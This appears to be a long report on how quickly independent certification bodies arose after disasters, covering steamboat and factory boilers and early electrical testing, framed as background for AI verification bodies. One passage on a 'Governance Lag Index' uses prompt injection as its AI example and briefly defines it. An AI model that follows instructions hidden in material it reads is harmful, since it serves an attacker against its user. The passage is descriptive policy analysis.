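# How long independent certification bodies took to appear after technological disasters

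## What is being timed, and how

An independent certification body is an organization that checks a product, plant or firm against a written standard, can grant or refuse approval, and does not belong to the firm it checks. Laboratories that test electrical appliances are one example. Many of these bodies started checking a technology only after it had done harm, such as when boilers burst, wiring set buildings on fire, medicines killed patients, or forged certificates let attackers pose as trusted websites.

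How long a certification body took to appear depends on the start and end dates chosen, so the same history can have more than one correct answer. The wait may be a year or two from a notorious disaster to the day a new body opened its office, but decades from the first death to the year when most products on sale had passed an outside check.

The choice of dates matters for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that develop them. Recent US bills and laws provide for independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are licensed or designated outside bodies that assess AI systems or their developers. Anyone who calls IVOs overdue or premature is comparing them with older certification bodies, and poorly chosen dates would make that comparison unreliable.

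### What counts as certification

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. The safety mark on a child's car seat is an example. Parents cannot crash-test the seat themselves, so they rely on someone who has. ISO publishes standards but does not certify anyone.

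Several related activities are often called certification. Inspection means checking a particular item on a particular day, as when a mechanic examines a car's brakes for its annual roadworthiness test. Auditing means reviewing records and procedures, as an accountant does with a charity's books. Accreditation means that a higher body approves the checkers themselves, as when an agency decides which garages may carry out the roadworthiness test. Regulation sets rules with legal force, such as the rule that a car without a valid test may not use the road. In practice these activities overlap. A certifier usually inspects and audits before it approves anything, and ISO notes that in some industries the law or a contract makes certification compulsory.

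Government inspectorates count as certification bodies if they do the same work as private ones. The international standards, in extracts reproduced by the electronic components trade association ECIA, also allow a certification body to be governmental or non-governmental, "with or without regulatory authority". An official who can keep a medicine off the market does much the same job as a private laboratory that can withhold its mark, and a count without officials would cover little of medicines or nuclear power.

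Inspectorates still need a separate label in any comparison, because averaging them with private bodies would hide differences in how each kind starts and when its refusals take effect. A legislature usually has to create an inspectorate, which can take years, but the inspectorate's refusals can then have legal force from the first day. A private body can start work within months, but its refusals have no consequences until a gatekeeper backs them, meaning a buyer, retailer, insurer, browser maker or authority that can shut uncertified products out of a market. A body that no manufacturer controls may still be funded by manufacturers' fees, so each case has separate entries for who pays and who appoints the managers.

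### Four dates and two delays

Each history has four dates. The first harm is the earliest documented serious harm of the kind the body later worked to prevent. The trigger disaster is the event that contemporaries or historians credit with prompting the creation of the body or the law behind it. The founding date is when the body came into legal existence or issued its first report. The working date is the first year in which the body met all four of these tests: it was independent, it used a written standard, it could refuse approval with real consequences, and it covered most of the relevant products or firms.

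Two subtractions follow:

founding delay = founding date − trigger disaster

working delay = working date − first harm

The founding delay measures how long institutions took to react after a disaster alarmed people, and the working delay measures how long the public used the technology without a check that could reliably stop a bad product.

This example, about portable gas heaters, is invented. In 1950 a faulty heater kills a family, the earliest such deaths on record. In 1962 a heater explodes at a holiday camp and kills 40 people. In 1964 the manufacturers' association opens a testing bureau with a written standard, but the manufacturers own the bureau. In 1967 they hand it over to a trust that no manufacturer controls. Shops keep selling heaters that the bureau has rejected until 1971, when insurers stop covering those shops. By then 35 per cent of the heaters sold carry the bureau's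 mark, and the share passes 50 per cent in 1974.

| Year | Independent? | Written standard? | Refusal has consequences? | Covers most heaters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | No | Yes | No | No (10% of sales) |
| 1967 | Yes | Yes | No | No (20%) |
| 1971 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (35%) |
| 1974 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (55%) |

The founding delay is 2 years (1962 to 1964), and the working delay is 24 years (1950 to 1974). Both figures are correct, so the heater industry can look quick or slow to respond depending on which one is quoted.

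In practice, these dates are less certain. If early deaths went unrecorded, the first recorded harm is later than the actual first harm, and the working delay is too short. Historians choose the trigger disaster knowing what followed it. Coverage is probably the hardest test to put a date on, because it requires market-share records that may not survive. The year a law or a gatekeeper made approval compulsory may have to be used instead.

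Some technologies have caused serious harm and still have no working independent certification body. For these open cases, we know only that the delay is longer than the time elapsed so far.

### Earlier counts

Older counts of regulatory lag mostly measure a different interval, from when a technology becomes feasible to the first law about it. By that measure, American aviation took 23 years, from the Wright brothers' flight in 1903 to the Air Commerce Act of 1926, while Britain regulated flying in 1920. An informal set of notes from June 2013 gives more cases. Hobbyists learned to trick the telephone network with tone generators in the mid-1960s, and Congress passed its main computer crime law about twenty years later. Driverless vehicles first completed the US military's desert race in 2005, and Nevada passed the first law on them in 2011.

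The same notes distinguish "regulatory delay", the time a usable technology spends waiting for permission, from "regulatory lag", the time the public spends waiting for rules on a technology already in use. Only the lag resembles a wait for certification, and only loosely. Nevada passed its law allowing driverless cars on the roads at the urging of Google, which was building them, and not in response to a disaster.

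The choice of end point can greatly change the measured lag. High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second, became possible in 1998, and by 2013 Congress had passed no law to restrain it. But after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, on 10 June the Securities and Exchange Commission published new rules for halting trading. The lag was therefore five weeks if timed from the crash to the Commission's rules, or more than a decade and still running in 2013 if timed from 1998 to a law. The Commission could act that quickly because it already existed and had authority over the exchanges.

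A later project gathered detailed studies of individual standards, most of which it paid for, in the hope of finding lessons for AI. In 2024 it published a list of about forty, on topics ranging from drug approval, nuclear power and payment card security to doping controls in boxing and the precautions against hypothetical moon life during Apollo 11. The organizer's starting impression was that standards take a very long time to form and spread. The list has columns for topic, author and link but none for dates, so a reader who wants to compare delays has to extract them from each study and decide each time what to count.

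### The Governance Lag Index

A common yardstick does exist, at least as a proposal. Wedd (2026), in *Quantifying the Governance Lag*, set out a Governance Lag Index (GLI) built from four dates: the first empirical documentation of a failure (T_doc), the first non-binding framework that addresses it (T_framework), the passing of a law (T_enact), and the point at which a regulator can levy fines or halt deployment (T_enforce). The formula is

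GLI = (T_framework − T_doc) + (T_enact − T_framework) + (T_enforce − T_enact)

The middle dates cancel, which leaves T_enforce − T_doc. The intermediate stages help to show where time went, but they have no effect on the total. Wedd then compared AI with four older industries:

| Industry | Failure that starts the clock | Event that stops it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Lion Air crash, October 2018 | Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, March 2019 | About 4.5 months |
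| Nuclear power | Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Shutdown order for Unit 1, July 1979 | About 4 months |
| Medicines | Trial data on the painkiller Vioxx, 2000 | New drug safety law, September 2007 | About 7 years |
| Finance | Collapse of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Volcker Rule on banks' own trading, July 2015 | About 82 months |
| Generative AI | Prompt injection documented, September 2022 | Nothing yet, as of March 2026 | Over 40 months |

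Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an AI model reads, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user.

The table counts lags from the failure itself, not from its documentation as the formula requires. In the nuclear row, Wedd's documentation date is October 1979, when a presidential commission reported on the accident. The shutdown order had come in July, so the formula would give a lag of minus three months.

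The end point is a bigger problem than the starting point. The period measured for aviation ends with an emergency order from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator of civil aircraft. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) took effect on 13 March 2019, 135 days after the Lion Air crash and three days after a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia. The agency issued it under powers it already held, so nobody had to pass a law, write a standard or found an organization.

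The nuclear figure is weaker still. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Order and Notice of Hearing*, from August 1979, refers to the order of 2 July, which required the plant's owner to keep the undamaged Unit 1 in cold shutdown. Its legal basis was an act of 1954. The July order came 96 days after the accident, nearer three months than four. Judge Stapleton recorded in a later appeal court opinion that Unit 1 had shut down for refuelling and maintenance before the accident, so the order only prevented it from restarting.

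For AI, by contrast, Wedd measures the time until some jurisdiction has enacted and enforced a statute that specifically requires technical protection against prompt injection before deployment. Wedd sets no such condition for aviation or nuclear power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, the two 737 MAX crashes led to an act of December 2020 that ordered major changes in how the FAA certifies aircraft. The act came about 26 months after the first crash, so timing aviation to a new law gives a figure nearly six times Wedd's.

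One can also reverse the comparison and give AI the easy end point, an urgent order from a regulator already in place. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily limit its processing of data through ChatGPT (Liguori and Foco, 2023). The authority's press release, quoted in Security Affairs' *Italy’s Data Protection Authority temporarily blocks ChatGPT over privacy concerns*, mentions a breach of users' conversations and payment details reported on 20 March, ten days before the order. Aviation's 135 days ended with the same kind of order, but a privacy breach is far smaller than a plane crash, so the two figures don't show that AI governance is thirteen times faster than aviation's.

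The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, roughly two years after prompt injection was documented, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Wedd does not stop the clock there because enforcement against this particular attack remains undefined. That is a good reason not to treat the Act as a cure, but it does not justify stopping aviation's clock at a grounding order, when Boeing's aircraft still had to be recertified and Congress had yet to act.

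The contrast between months for older industries and years for AI has spread beyond the working paper. Failure-First's *Every Industry Has Done This* (2026), a popular version from the research project that published Wedd's paper, calls the older figures "the benchmarks" and wrongly counts the 4.5 months from the second crash.

The project's data have grown from ten events, which Failure-First (2026) called too few for statistical conclusions, to 90 in Failure-First's *How long does it take for a government to respond*. The later version more openly attributes the gap between AI and the older industries to "institutional readiness", since aviation had its regulators in place while governments are building AI's after deployment. The shortest lag in that set, 65 days, ran from a Waymo robotaxi's near miss with a school bus to a recall through the US road safety regulator, which already had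 authority over the vehicles. Some dates remain doubtful. A further Failure-First update, with 133 entries, puts the start of the AI Act's prohibitions in February 2026, a year later than the 90-event version does.

Only 9 of the 90 events had reached enforcement, after a median of 2,032 days, or about five and a half years. That median excludes the other 81 events, which are still open. Some of them may never close, so the median probably understates the typical wait.

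## Steam boilers

A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire heats water under pressure. If the shell breaks, much of the hot water turns to steam at once, and the blast can wreck a ship or a building. In the nineteenth century, boilers powered both riverboats and factories. Government officials came to inspect boilers on boats, while insurers and owners' associations led the inspection of those on land.

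### Steamboats before 1838

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful American steamboat in 1807. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the first deadly boiler explosion came on 9 June 1816, when scalding water burst over the crew of the Washington near Marietta, Ohio. This report uses that date for the first harm from steamboats.

Good ideas for preventing explosions appeared almost at once. In 1817 a panel appointed by Philadelphia's city council recommended testing boilers under pressure, much as gunmakers tested barrels. It also recommended fitting every boiler with two safety valves, which release steam when the pressure gets too high, and locking one so that a crew in a hurry couldn't weigh it down. The state legislature ignored both proposals, but they reappeared in federal law 35 years later. Alabama began requiring steamboat inspections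 in 1826 and other states followed, but their laws applied only to travel within each state.

Congress took up boiler safety after particular disasters and then dropped the issue. In 1824 the steamboat Aetna exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, 1994). A bill for an inquiry into banning high-pressure boilers failed soon after it left committee. In February 1830 an explosion on the Helen McGregor at Memphis killed about 60. A bill of 1832, which also failed, would have provided federally funded inspections and banned crews from building up steam without enough water while a boat was stopped.

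The Helen McGregor explosion led Treasury Secretary Samuel Ingham to pay the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to find out why boilers exploded. The scientist Alexander Dallas Bache put the cost of the experiments at about $1,500, and historians regard the payment as the first federal research grant. Between 1831 and 1836, Bache's team experimented with a small glass boiler and a three-foot iron one, and blew up others in a quarry outside the city.

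Many steam engineers believed that water entering an overheated boiler flashed into explosive steam. The team found that adding water lowered the pressure, and adding more lowered it further. The experiments also ruled out the theory that the water broke down into hydrogen, which then exploded. A slow rise in pressure burst a boiler as violently as a sudden one. Metal that the water no longer covered grew weak from repeated heating and cooling. The Institute recommended inspection and certification, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties. It serialized the report in its journal but otherwise printed only 500 copies, and few people on the rivers knew of the report.

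In January 1838 the Senate passed a steamboat bill at President Van Buren's urging, but the House would not pass it. On 25 April all four boilers of the Moselle, one of the fastest boats on the Ohio, exploded near Cincinnati. Langlois and colleagues give 151 deaths, while White (2019) gives 81 in *Blood and Steam*. The House then passed the bill, which became law on 7 July, 73 days after the explosion.

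### What inspectors could do under the Act of 1838

Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required owners to have hulls inspected once a year and boilers every six months. A federal district judge appointed the inspectors when an owner or master applied. The inspectors could not have a financial interest in making engines or boilers, but the owner paid each of them five dollars a visit.

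The boiler inspector had to certify the age of the boilers and whether, in his opinion, they were sound. The Act set no test, maximum pressure or minimum metal thickness, and it gave him no power to order repairs. An owner who failed to hand in a certificate lost the boat's licence and risked a $500 penalty, but the Act did not require the customs collector to refuse a licence when the certificate was unfavourable.

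The Yale chemist Benjamin Silliman warned in 1838 that steamboat companies would buy off poorly paid inspectors. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) reports that a few inspectors climbed inside the boilers, most made cursory checks, and some collected their fees without going near the wharves.

Congress relied more on the courts. An explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, and crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour. Few people sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

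One of the Act's few precise operating rules may have done harm. Crews had to open the safety valve whenever a boat stopped, to keep the pressure down. On most boats the main shaft also drove the pump that fed the boiler, so the pump stopped with the boat and no water replaced the escaping steam. White blames the rule for boilers running dry in port, where most explosions happened.

The inspectors of 1838 had no written standard to apply, and their refusal to certify a boiler had no real consequences. Each inspector answered only to the judge who had appointed him, so they did not form a single body.

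### The Act of 1852

The Steamboat Act of 30 August 1852 supplied most of what was missing. The President appointed nine supervising inspectors, who met as a board at least once a year to make rules. In each main port, the customs collector, the supervising inspector and the district judge together chose one inspector of hulls and one of boilers, subject to the Treasury Secretary's approval.

Every year the boiler inspector had to carry out a hydrostatic test, filling the boiler with cold water and pumping up the pressure. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler leaks during the test instead of exploding. The Act's standard was a new boiler 42 inches across, made of good iron plate a quarter of an inch thick. Such a boiler could work at no more than 110 pounds per square inch and had to withstand 165 in the test, 50 percent more.

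Inspectors rated other high-pressure boilers by their strength relative to this standard. At a given pressure and thickness, the stress in a cylindrical shell is proportional to its diameter. Inspectors would therefore have rated a 48-inch boiler of the same plate at about 96 pounds (110 × 42 ÷ 48) and tested it at 144.

Inspectors who refused a certificate had to give their reasons in a signed statement. No board could inspect the boat again until the owner had dealt with the objections, and running it with passengers in the meantime brought the same penalties as running without a licence. Inspectors could also order repairs between annual visits, question witnesses under oath, and license engineers and pilots or revoke their licences. One safety valve could be put beyond the crew's reach, as the Philadelphia panel had wanted.

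Langlois and colleagues write that the government took over the cost of inspection, but the Act still charged owners between $20 and $35 a year, depending on tonnage. The money now went to the Treasury, which paid each inspector a fixed salary of between $200 and $2,000, so an inspector no longer lost income by being strict. The Act also voided any inspection by someone with an interest in the vessel.

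The Act's gaps were mostly in supervision and scope. An owner could appeal a refusal to the supervising inspector, but a supervising inspector who thought a local board too lenient could only report it to the Treasury. Alfred Guthrie, one of the nine supervising inspectors, complained in 1853 that he had "no power over what the local inspectors do". The Act did not ban racing, exempted ferries, tugs and small canal steamers, and left boats without passengers under the old system.

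According to Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law*, the law took effect on the western rivers on 1 January 1853 and elsewhere on 1 March, but Congress let inspectors excuse some owners for up to 90 days. Many western boats had been running at steam pressures of 200 pounds or more, so owners had to rebuild engines to meet the new limit. Bernhardt found owners wishing for the old inspectors, who "never gave them any trouble". In March 1853, the Cincinnati inspectors cited 14 people for employing unlicensed pilots and engineers.

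### The 33 days

On 28 July 1852 the steamer Henry Clay caught fire on the Hudson during a race, and at least 70 people died. The President signed the new Act 33 days later. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note on lessons for AI regulation, describes Congress as acting in great haste under public pressure.

The bill was well advanced before the Henry Clay burned. Steamboat men had met in the river cities to discuss its provisions and had sent delegates to Washington. Bernhardt cites a letter of 1 May 1852 to Senator John Davis about safety devices. Another letter, apparently of 3 May, concerns the Act's central number, a 110-pound limit on boiler pressure, which Louisville owners said would stretch the trip from New Orleans to a month. If that date is right, the limit was being disputed twelve weeks before the fire.

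In February 1848, a House committee had already reported *A Bill Supplementary to an act, approved July seventh*, which would have amended the 1838 inspection rules. That August, Davis presented a Senate committee's report on steamer losses.

A real inspection body took 14 years to appear after the Moselle, the disaster that first pushed Congress into regulating steamboats. The bill was signed 33 days after the last notorious disaster, a fire that may well have hurried the final votes. The House passed it on 25 August by 147 to 27, according to Voteview's *32nd Congress > House > Vote 303*. But the drafting had taken months, after years of pressure for reform, and the detailed boiler tests were a response to a long run of explosions rather than a fire.

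### Were the rivers already becoming safer?

In 1966 the historian John Burke described the steamboat laws as an overdue correction to a failed system. He argued that public outrage and the arguments of scientifically informed people wore down the belief that an owner's self-interest would protect passengers. Langlois and colleagues accepted that the Act of 1852 reduced explosions, but denied that steamboating had been out of control before it.

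They based this on new data for the western rivers from 1825 to 1860. Denault had used two steamboat directories to correct the old counts of explosions and deaths, which relied on newspapers and government reports. Using estimates of the miles that passengers and crew travelled, deaths per million person-miles were about 1.15 in 1830, the worst year, and 0.12 in 1852. They fell to 0.004 in 1853, the Act's first year, and were 0.04 in 1860. For comparison, American cars killed 0.18 people per million vehicle-miles in the mid-1920s.

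The drop from 1852 to 1853 looks like a 27-fold improvement, but single years are unreliable. Multiplying the rates back out gives ten deaths in 1853 and 114 in 1854. Grouping the same figures into eight-year periods gives a steadier picture:

| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per million person-miles | Deaths per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1837–1844 | 74 | 777 | 0.012 | 0.13 |
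| 1845–1852 | 103 | 1,191 | 0.009 | 0.10 |
| 1853–1860 | 47 | 578 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

Langlois and colleagues then tried to separate the law's effect from the existing trend. Their main equation was

log(explosions per million person-miles) = a + b × year + c × log(age of fleet) + d × log(crowding) + e × law

where "law" is 1 from 1853 onwards and 0 before. The estimate for b was −0.176, a fall of about 16 per cent a year with age and crowding held constant. The estimate for e was −1.049, which means about 65 per cent fewer explosions than the trend alone would have produced. For deaths the corresponding reduction was about 83 per cent. A similar term for the Act of 1838 never had a statistically significant effect.

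They also checked whether the same equation could describe the years before and after the change, and found that it could not. Their arithmetic seems to contain an error. They print a test statistic of 5.31, but their own sums give about 3.9, which is still above the threshold of 2.71.

The researchers projected the earlier trend forward and got more than four times as many explosions per mile in 1853 as actually happened, but less than twice as many in 1860. So the Act seems to have brought forward some safety improvements that would have happened anyway. They credit the earlier progress to many small improvements in machinery and to more concentrated ownership, which gave owners more reason to supervise their crews. Around 1850, many boats were also fitted with a separate "doctor" pump, which kept feeding water to the boiler while the boat was stopped.

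The case against Burke is stronger for explosions than for deaths. Explosions per mile fell between 1839 and 1852, but deaths per mile were slightly higher in 1852 than in 1839, probably because the boats that exploded were larger and more crowded.

Sources also disagree about the raw counts. White, using another historian's figures, reports 28 explosions in 1847–1851 and 28 in 1853–1857. The rates in Langlois and colleagues imply 68 and 29. The two counts nearly agree for the years after the Act, so the estimated size of its effect depends heavily on which count is correct for the years before it. White adds that almost all the boats that exploded in 1853–1857 were built before the Act, whose construction rules did not apply to them.

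Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation. Their equations include no measure of research, so this is a conjecture. Another difficulty is that boatmen had little access to the Franklin Institute's results, printed in 500 copies, until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000.

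### The Sultana and the Act of 1871

On 27 April 1865 the steamboat Sultana exploded on the Mississippi near Memphis while carrying more than 2,000 people, most of them Union soldiers released from Confederate prisons. Estimates of the dead range from over 1,500 to over 1,700. Her inspection certificate allowed 376 passengers, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. Shortly before the explosion, a mechanic had patched a leaking boiler, though he thought it needed a more thorough repair.

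The written rules were adequate to stop that voyage, but nobody at the wharf had the power to stop it. White argues that a new inspection after the repair could have kept the boat in port, and that the captain objected to the crowding but army officers overruled him.

The Act of 1871 dealt mainly with administration. It put the Steamboat Inspection Service under a single supervising inspector-general, extended licensing to masters and other officers, and updated the boiler specifications. It also let inspectors limit passenger numbers by vessel size, whereas the Act of 1852 had tied such limits mainly to long voyages.

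The best working date for steamboats is 1853. From that year the inspectors were independent, used a written standard, could keep a boat from sailing with passengers, and covered most passenger steamers. The working delay is therefore 37 years, counted from the Washington in 1816. Someone who takes the Sultana as evidence that refusals still had too little effect would choose 1871, which gives a delay of 55 years. The founding delay, from the Moselle to the Act of 1852, is 14 years.

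### Factory boilers and their insurers

None of these Acts applied to boilers on land. In Britain, mill owners and engineers around William Fairbairn founded the Manchester Steam Users' Association in the mid-1850s. Members paid a subscription, and the association sent its own inspectors to examine their boilers. By the end of the decade, a separate company offered insurance along with inspection.

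A boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim, Germany, in 1865, and local boiler owners set up an inspection association the following year. Similar associations spread through the German states and became today's TÜV testing companies. The associations' members were boiler owners, so the associations were independent of any single factory but not of factory owners as a group.

In 1854 a boiler explosion at a railway-car works in Hartford, Connecticut, killed about 20 people. Several young men in the city began meeting to discuss the causes of such accidents. In 1866, 12 years after the explosion, the state chartered an inspection business, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company.

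Hartford sold inspection and insurance together. Before covering a boiler, the company sent an inspector to examine it under steam and again when it was cold and empty. He looked inside for corrosion and scale, and tapped the plates with a hammer, since thin or cracked metal makes a different sound from solid metal. He checked the gauges and the safety valve and set a maximum pressure. The owner then received a list of repairs, and the inspector returned regularly while the policy ran.

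The owner's premium paid for these visits, but the insurer paid for the damage if a boiler exploded. An inspector who overlooked a crack to please a customer could cost his employer a great deal of money, which gave him a far better incentive than the five-dollar fee of 1838 had. However, an owner the company refused to insure could still run his boiler in most places, and an owner who never applied faced no inspection at all.

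State law closed that gap, beginning in Massachusetts. In March 1905 a boiler at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton shot up through the building, which collapsed and burned, killing 58 people. Most accounts give the date as 20 March, some as the 10th. In 1907 the state created a Board of Boiler Rules, made up of boiler makers, users, insurers and operating engineers, and issued rules for construction and inspection. Insurance inspectors still did much of the inspection work, now with the state's authority.

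Other states began writing their own rules, and because a boiler that was legal in one state could be illegal in another, manufacturers had good reason to want a single standard. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee in 1911, and its first boiler code, the 1914 edition, came out early in 1915. The code set out how to design, build and test a boiler, but compliance was mandatory only when a state law, a buyer or an insurer required it.

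In 1919 the chief boiler inspectors of several states and cities formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. They wanted each jurisdiction to accept boilers built and inspected elsewhere to the code. The board registers boilers and commissions inspectors, which makes it partly an accreditation body.

The founding delay for American factory boilers is 12 years, from the Hartford explosion of 1854 to the insurance company of 1866. In Germany it was one year. The working delay in Massachusetts is longer than the 53 years between the Hartford explosion and the rules of 1907, because factory boilers had been exploding long before 1854. The country as a whole has no single working date because each state had to pass its own law.

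### The last state

South Carolina had no boiler law until 2005. According to the National Board's autumn 2005 bulletin, 27 sponsors had introduced 20 bills over 30 years, and only the last got out of committee. The main opponents were businesses that used pressure equipment. They particularly disliked the idea of rules for pressure vessels, such as unheated tanks of compressed gas. Under the state senate's procedures, a single senator could also stall a bill by objecting.

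The bulletin describes its own side's mistakes. Supporters wrote letters and testified at hearings, but apparently held no formal meeting with the businesses until 2004. They also had no accident statistics to show legislators, because without a boiler law nobody had to report accidents.

In 2003 some boiler companies, worried about the equipment they were seeing, asked the National Board for help. It sent legislators a special issue pointing out that South Carolina was the only state without a law on pressure equipment. The new bill followed Alabama's recent act and left out pressure vessels, and the organized opposition disappeared.

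On 30 March 2005, after the bill had passed the state senate, an explosion in Columbia killed a 47-year-old boiler operator, Tommy Jarvis. His family lobbied the legislature and telephoned the governor's office the night before his deadline. The governor, who had promised voters to resist excessive regulation, let the bill become law unsigned on 18 May. That was 49 days after the explosion, but as with the Moselle and the Henry Clay, legislators were already considering the bill before the disaster.

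The act accepted the ASME code as the standard for new boilers and allowed insurers' inspectors to check boilers at no cost to the state, provided they passed an examination or held an equivalent qualification. It exempted boilers used in manufacturing or to generate electricity as long as their owners filed inspection reports on time. Regular inspections were due to begin on 1 January 2006, almost a century after Massachusetts issued its rules.

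## Electrical equipment

Insurers took the lead in checking electrical equipment, as they had with factory boilers, but they began much sooner after the technology arrived. New York's fire insurers wrote the first American wiring rules in 1881, the year electrical fires broke out across New England's mills. A laboratory that tested the equipment opened 13 years later, and regular checks on the products manufacturers were shipping began 12 years after that.

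### Fires in the mills

The first electric lights in the mills were arc lamps, in which a current jumps a gap between two carbon rods and heats their tips until they glow. The technology was very new in 1878, when the managers of one Connecticut company were following Charles Brush's development of his arc system, according to Connecticut Explored's *The Bright Lights of Willimantic*.

Edward Atkinson ran a Boston fire insurance company owned by the mills it insured. In *The Prevention of Loss by Fire* (1900), he recalled that the first arc lighting systems had bare wires, sometimes one directly above another. Fires were "very frequent" in the first year, though none caused a very heavy loss.

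The number usually given for these fires is 23, but sources describe it differently. Earley (2021) writes in *125 and Counting* that the associated mill insurers had electrical fires in 23 of the 65 mills they covered in New England. The company Formlink Systems quotes a 1946 article by Allen Coggeshall, in which 65 installations of electric lighting "were followed by 23 fires in six months". Coggeshall's version is more plausible. Atkinson's company alone had 110 members by 1851, so 65 is far too few for all the mills the group insured thirty years later, but it could well be the number with electric light. In that case, 35 per cent of the electrically lit mills had a fire within six months, or fewer if some mills had more than one.

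On 6 May 1881 Thomas Edison wrote to the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, the city's association of fire insurers, that his own system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". The textbook *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician* discusses that letter alongside the 23 New England fires. Edison sold incandescent lamps, which glow inside a sealed bulb. In a January 1882 bulletin, the Edison Electric Light Co complained that fires from arc lights had prejudiced insurers against electric lighting in general.

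The insurers regulated both arc and incandescent lamps. The New York Board of Fire Underwriters' *Text of 1881 "Code"*, adopted on 19 October, has five short rules. The first required wires with 50 per cent more conductivity than the lamps needed. For a given current, the heat in a wire is proportional to its resistance, so this cut the heating by a third. Wires had to have a double coating of insulation and be eight inches apart for arc lamps, or two and a half inches for incandescent ones. Arc lamps needed glass globes, closed at the bottom to catch falling bits of hot carbon.

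A customer who wanted electric light also had to send in an electrician's estimate of the current required, three feet of the proposed wire, and the electrician's certificate of how much current the wire could carry. The customer chose the electrician, so this was not yet an independent check.

The National Board of Fire Underwriters, which represented insurers across the country, adopted the New York rules in 1882. Boston's insurers issued similar rules a month later, according to an insurance official's account reprinted in Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC* (1999). The mill insurers wrote their own rules, and Atkinson claimed in 1900 that his company had yet to meet "the first considerable loss" from electricity. He was praising his own firm's work, but the firm would have had to pay for such losses.

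### Merrill's laboratory

The New York rules called for "approved" insulation and "approved" fastenings. Local inspectors had more and more products to judge as inventors brought out new switches, sockets and wires.

William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer trained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was an inspector for Boston's fire insurers. He urged them to set up a system for testing electrical equipment before it went on sale, but they refused. The refusal is described in *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorized history of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which Merrill later founded.

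Merrill's opportunity came from the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago. Its organizers had run miles of wiring through temporary buildings faced with plaster and jute, and in 1892 the insurers considered refusing to cover the buildings. The insurers remembered the Chicago fire of 1871 and worried most about the Palace of Electricity. Chicago's insurance associations brought Merrill in from Boston to examine the wiring, the exhibits and the fire alarms. He followed the fire patrols around the site and made notes. The insurers then agreed to write the policies, at least partly because of his inspections.

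No disaster at the fair explains why Merrill started his laboratory. Earley writes that the jute frequently caught fire, while UL Research Institutes' *Our History* describes a fair without a major electrical fire. Both accounts can be true if the electrical fires were small. The worst fire during the fair killed twelve firemen at the Cold Storage Building, and investigators blamed the design of a smokestack. A far larger fire burned through the empty fairgrounds in July 1894, more than three months after Merrill's laboratory began issuing reports.

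The founding had more to do with money. Insurers faced losses from equipment they didn't understand, and they could refuse to cover a building until somebody explained the equipment. Manufacturers also had a motive, and after Merrill met many of them at the fair, they began asking him how to confirm that their products were safe.

Two regional insurance organizations provided modest funding for Merrill's Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, which had two employees and $350 of equipment. *Engineering Progress* reports that some electrical manufacturers also backed it. Merrill rented a room above a fire patrol station in Chicago and put in a pine floor and a workbench. An assistant built the testing apparatus with ordinary electrical tools.

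The laboratory's first report, dated 24 March 1894, concerned an asbestos paper sold as "Noncombustible Insulation". The maker claimed that it was fireproof and did not absorb moisture. Merrill found that it was fireproof but absorbed moisture and could not count as electrical insulation.

Even if the paper had passed a fire test, it could still have been dangerous in other ways. *Engineering Progress* acknowledges that the early work of UL and other fire experts helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools, long before its danger to the lungs was widely understood.

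The National Board soon began contributing money, and in 1895 the laboratory completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 a test.

### One code instead of five

Merrill could test a switch, but a safe switch on badly installed wiring could still start a fire. By 1896 the country had five conflicting wiring codes. Power companies complained that they had to throw out stocks of material because the rules had changed again.

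One disagreement was over how much current a wire could safely carry. For heavy size 0000 copper wire, the mill insurers allowed 175 amperes and the National Board allowed 218. Heating rises with the square of the current, so the higher limit produced about 55 per cent more heat. A. E. Kennelly, a consulting engineer who had measured the heating of wires, put the temperature rise at 10°C under the mill insurers' limit and about 14°C under the National Board's. He considered a wire safe if a person could keep a hand closed around it, which allowed a rise of about 20°C in summer. Both limits passed his test, but a contractor who ran 200 amperes through the wire would comply with the National Board's rules and break the mill insurers'.

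Kennelly was speaking in New York in March 1896, at the first meeting of the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules, which brought together insurers, engineers, architects and electrical companies. In 1890, insurers and the electrical industry had formed a joint bureau that produced a code, but its president never called another meeting. William Brophy, speaking for the power companies, complained that the insurers had since changed the rules without them.

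The conference decided that equipment manufacturers could attend and speak but not vote on rules. S. D. Greene of General Electric sat on the committee that proposed this and signed its report. The power companies kept their vote. Insurers held three of the seven seats on the committee that was to prepare the code, and Merrill had one of them.

Some delegates worried that standards would be too demanding. Francis Jones of the Postal Telegraph Company warned that expensive standards would "stagnate the whole business", as he believed British rules had done in London.

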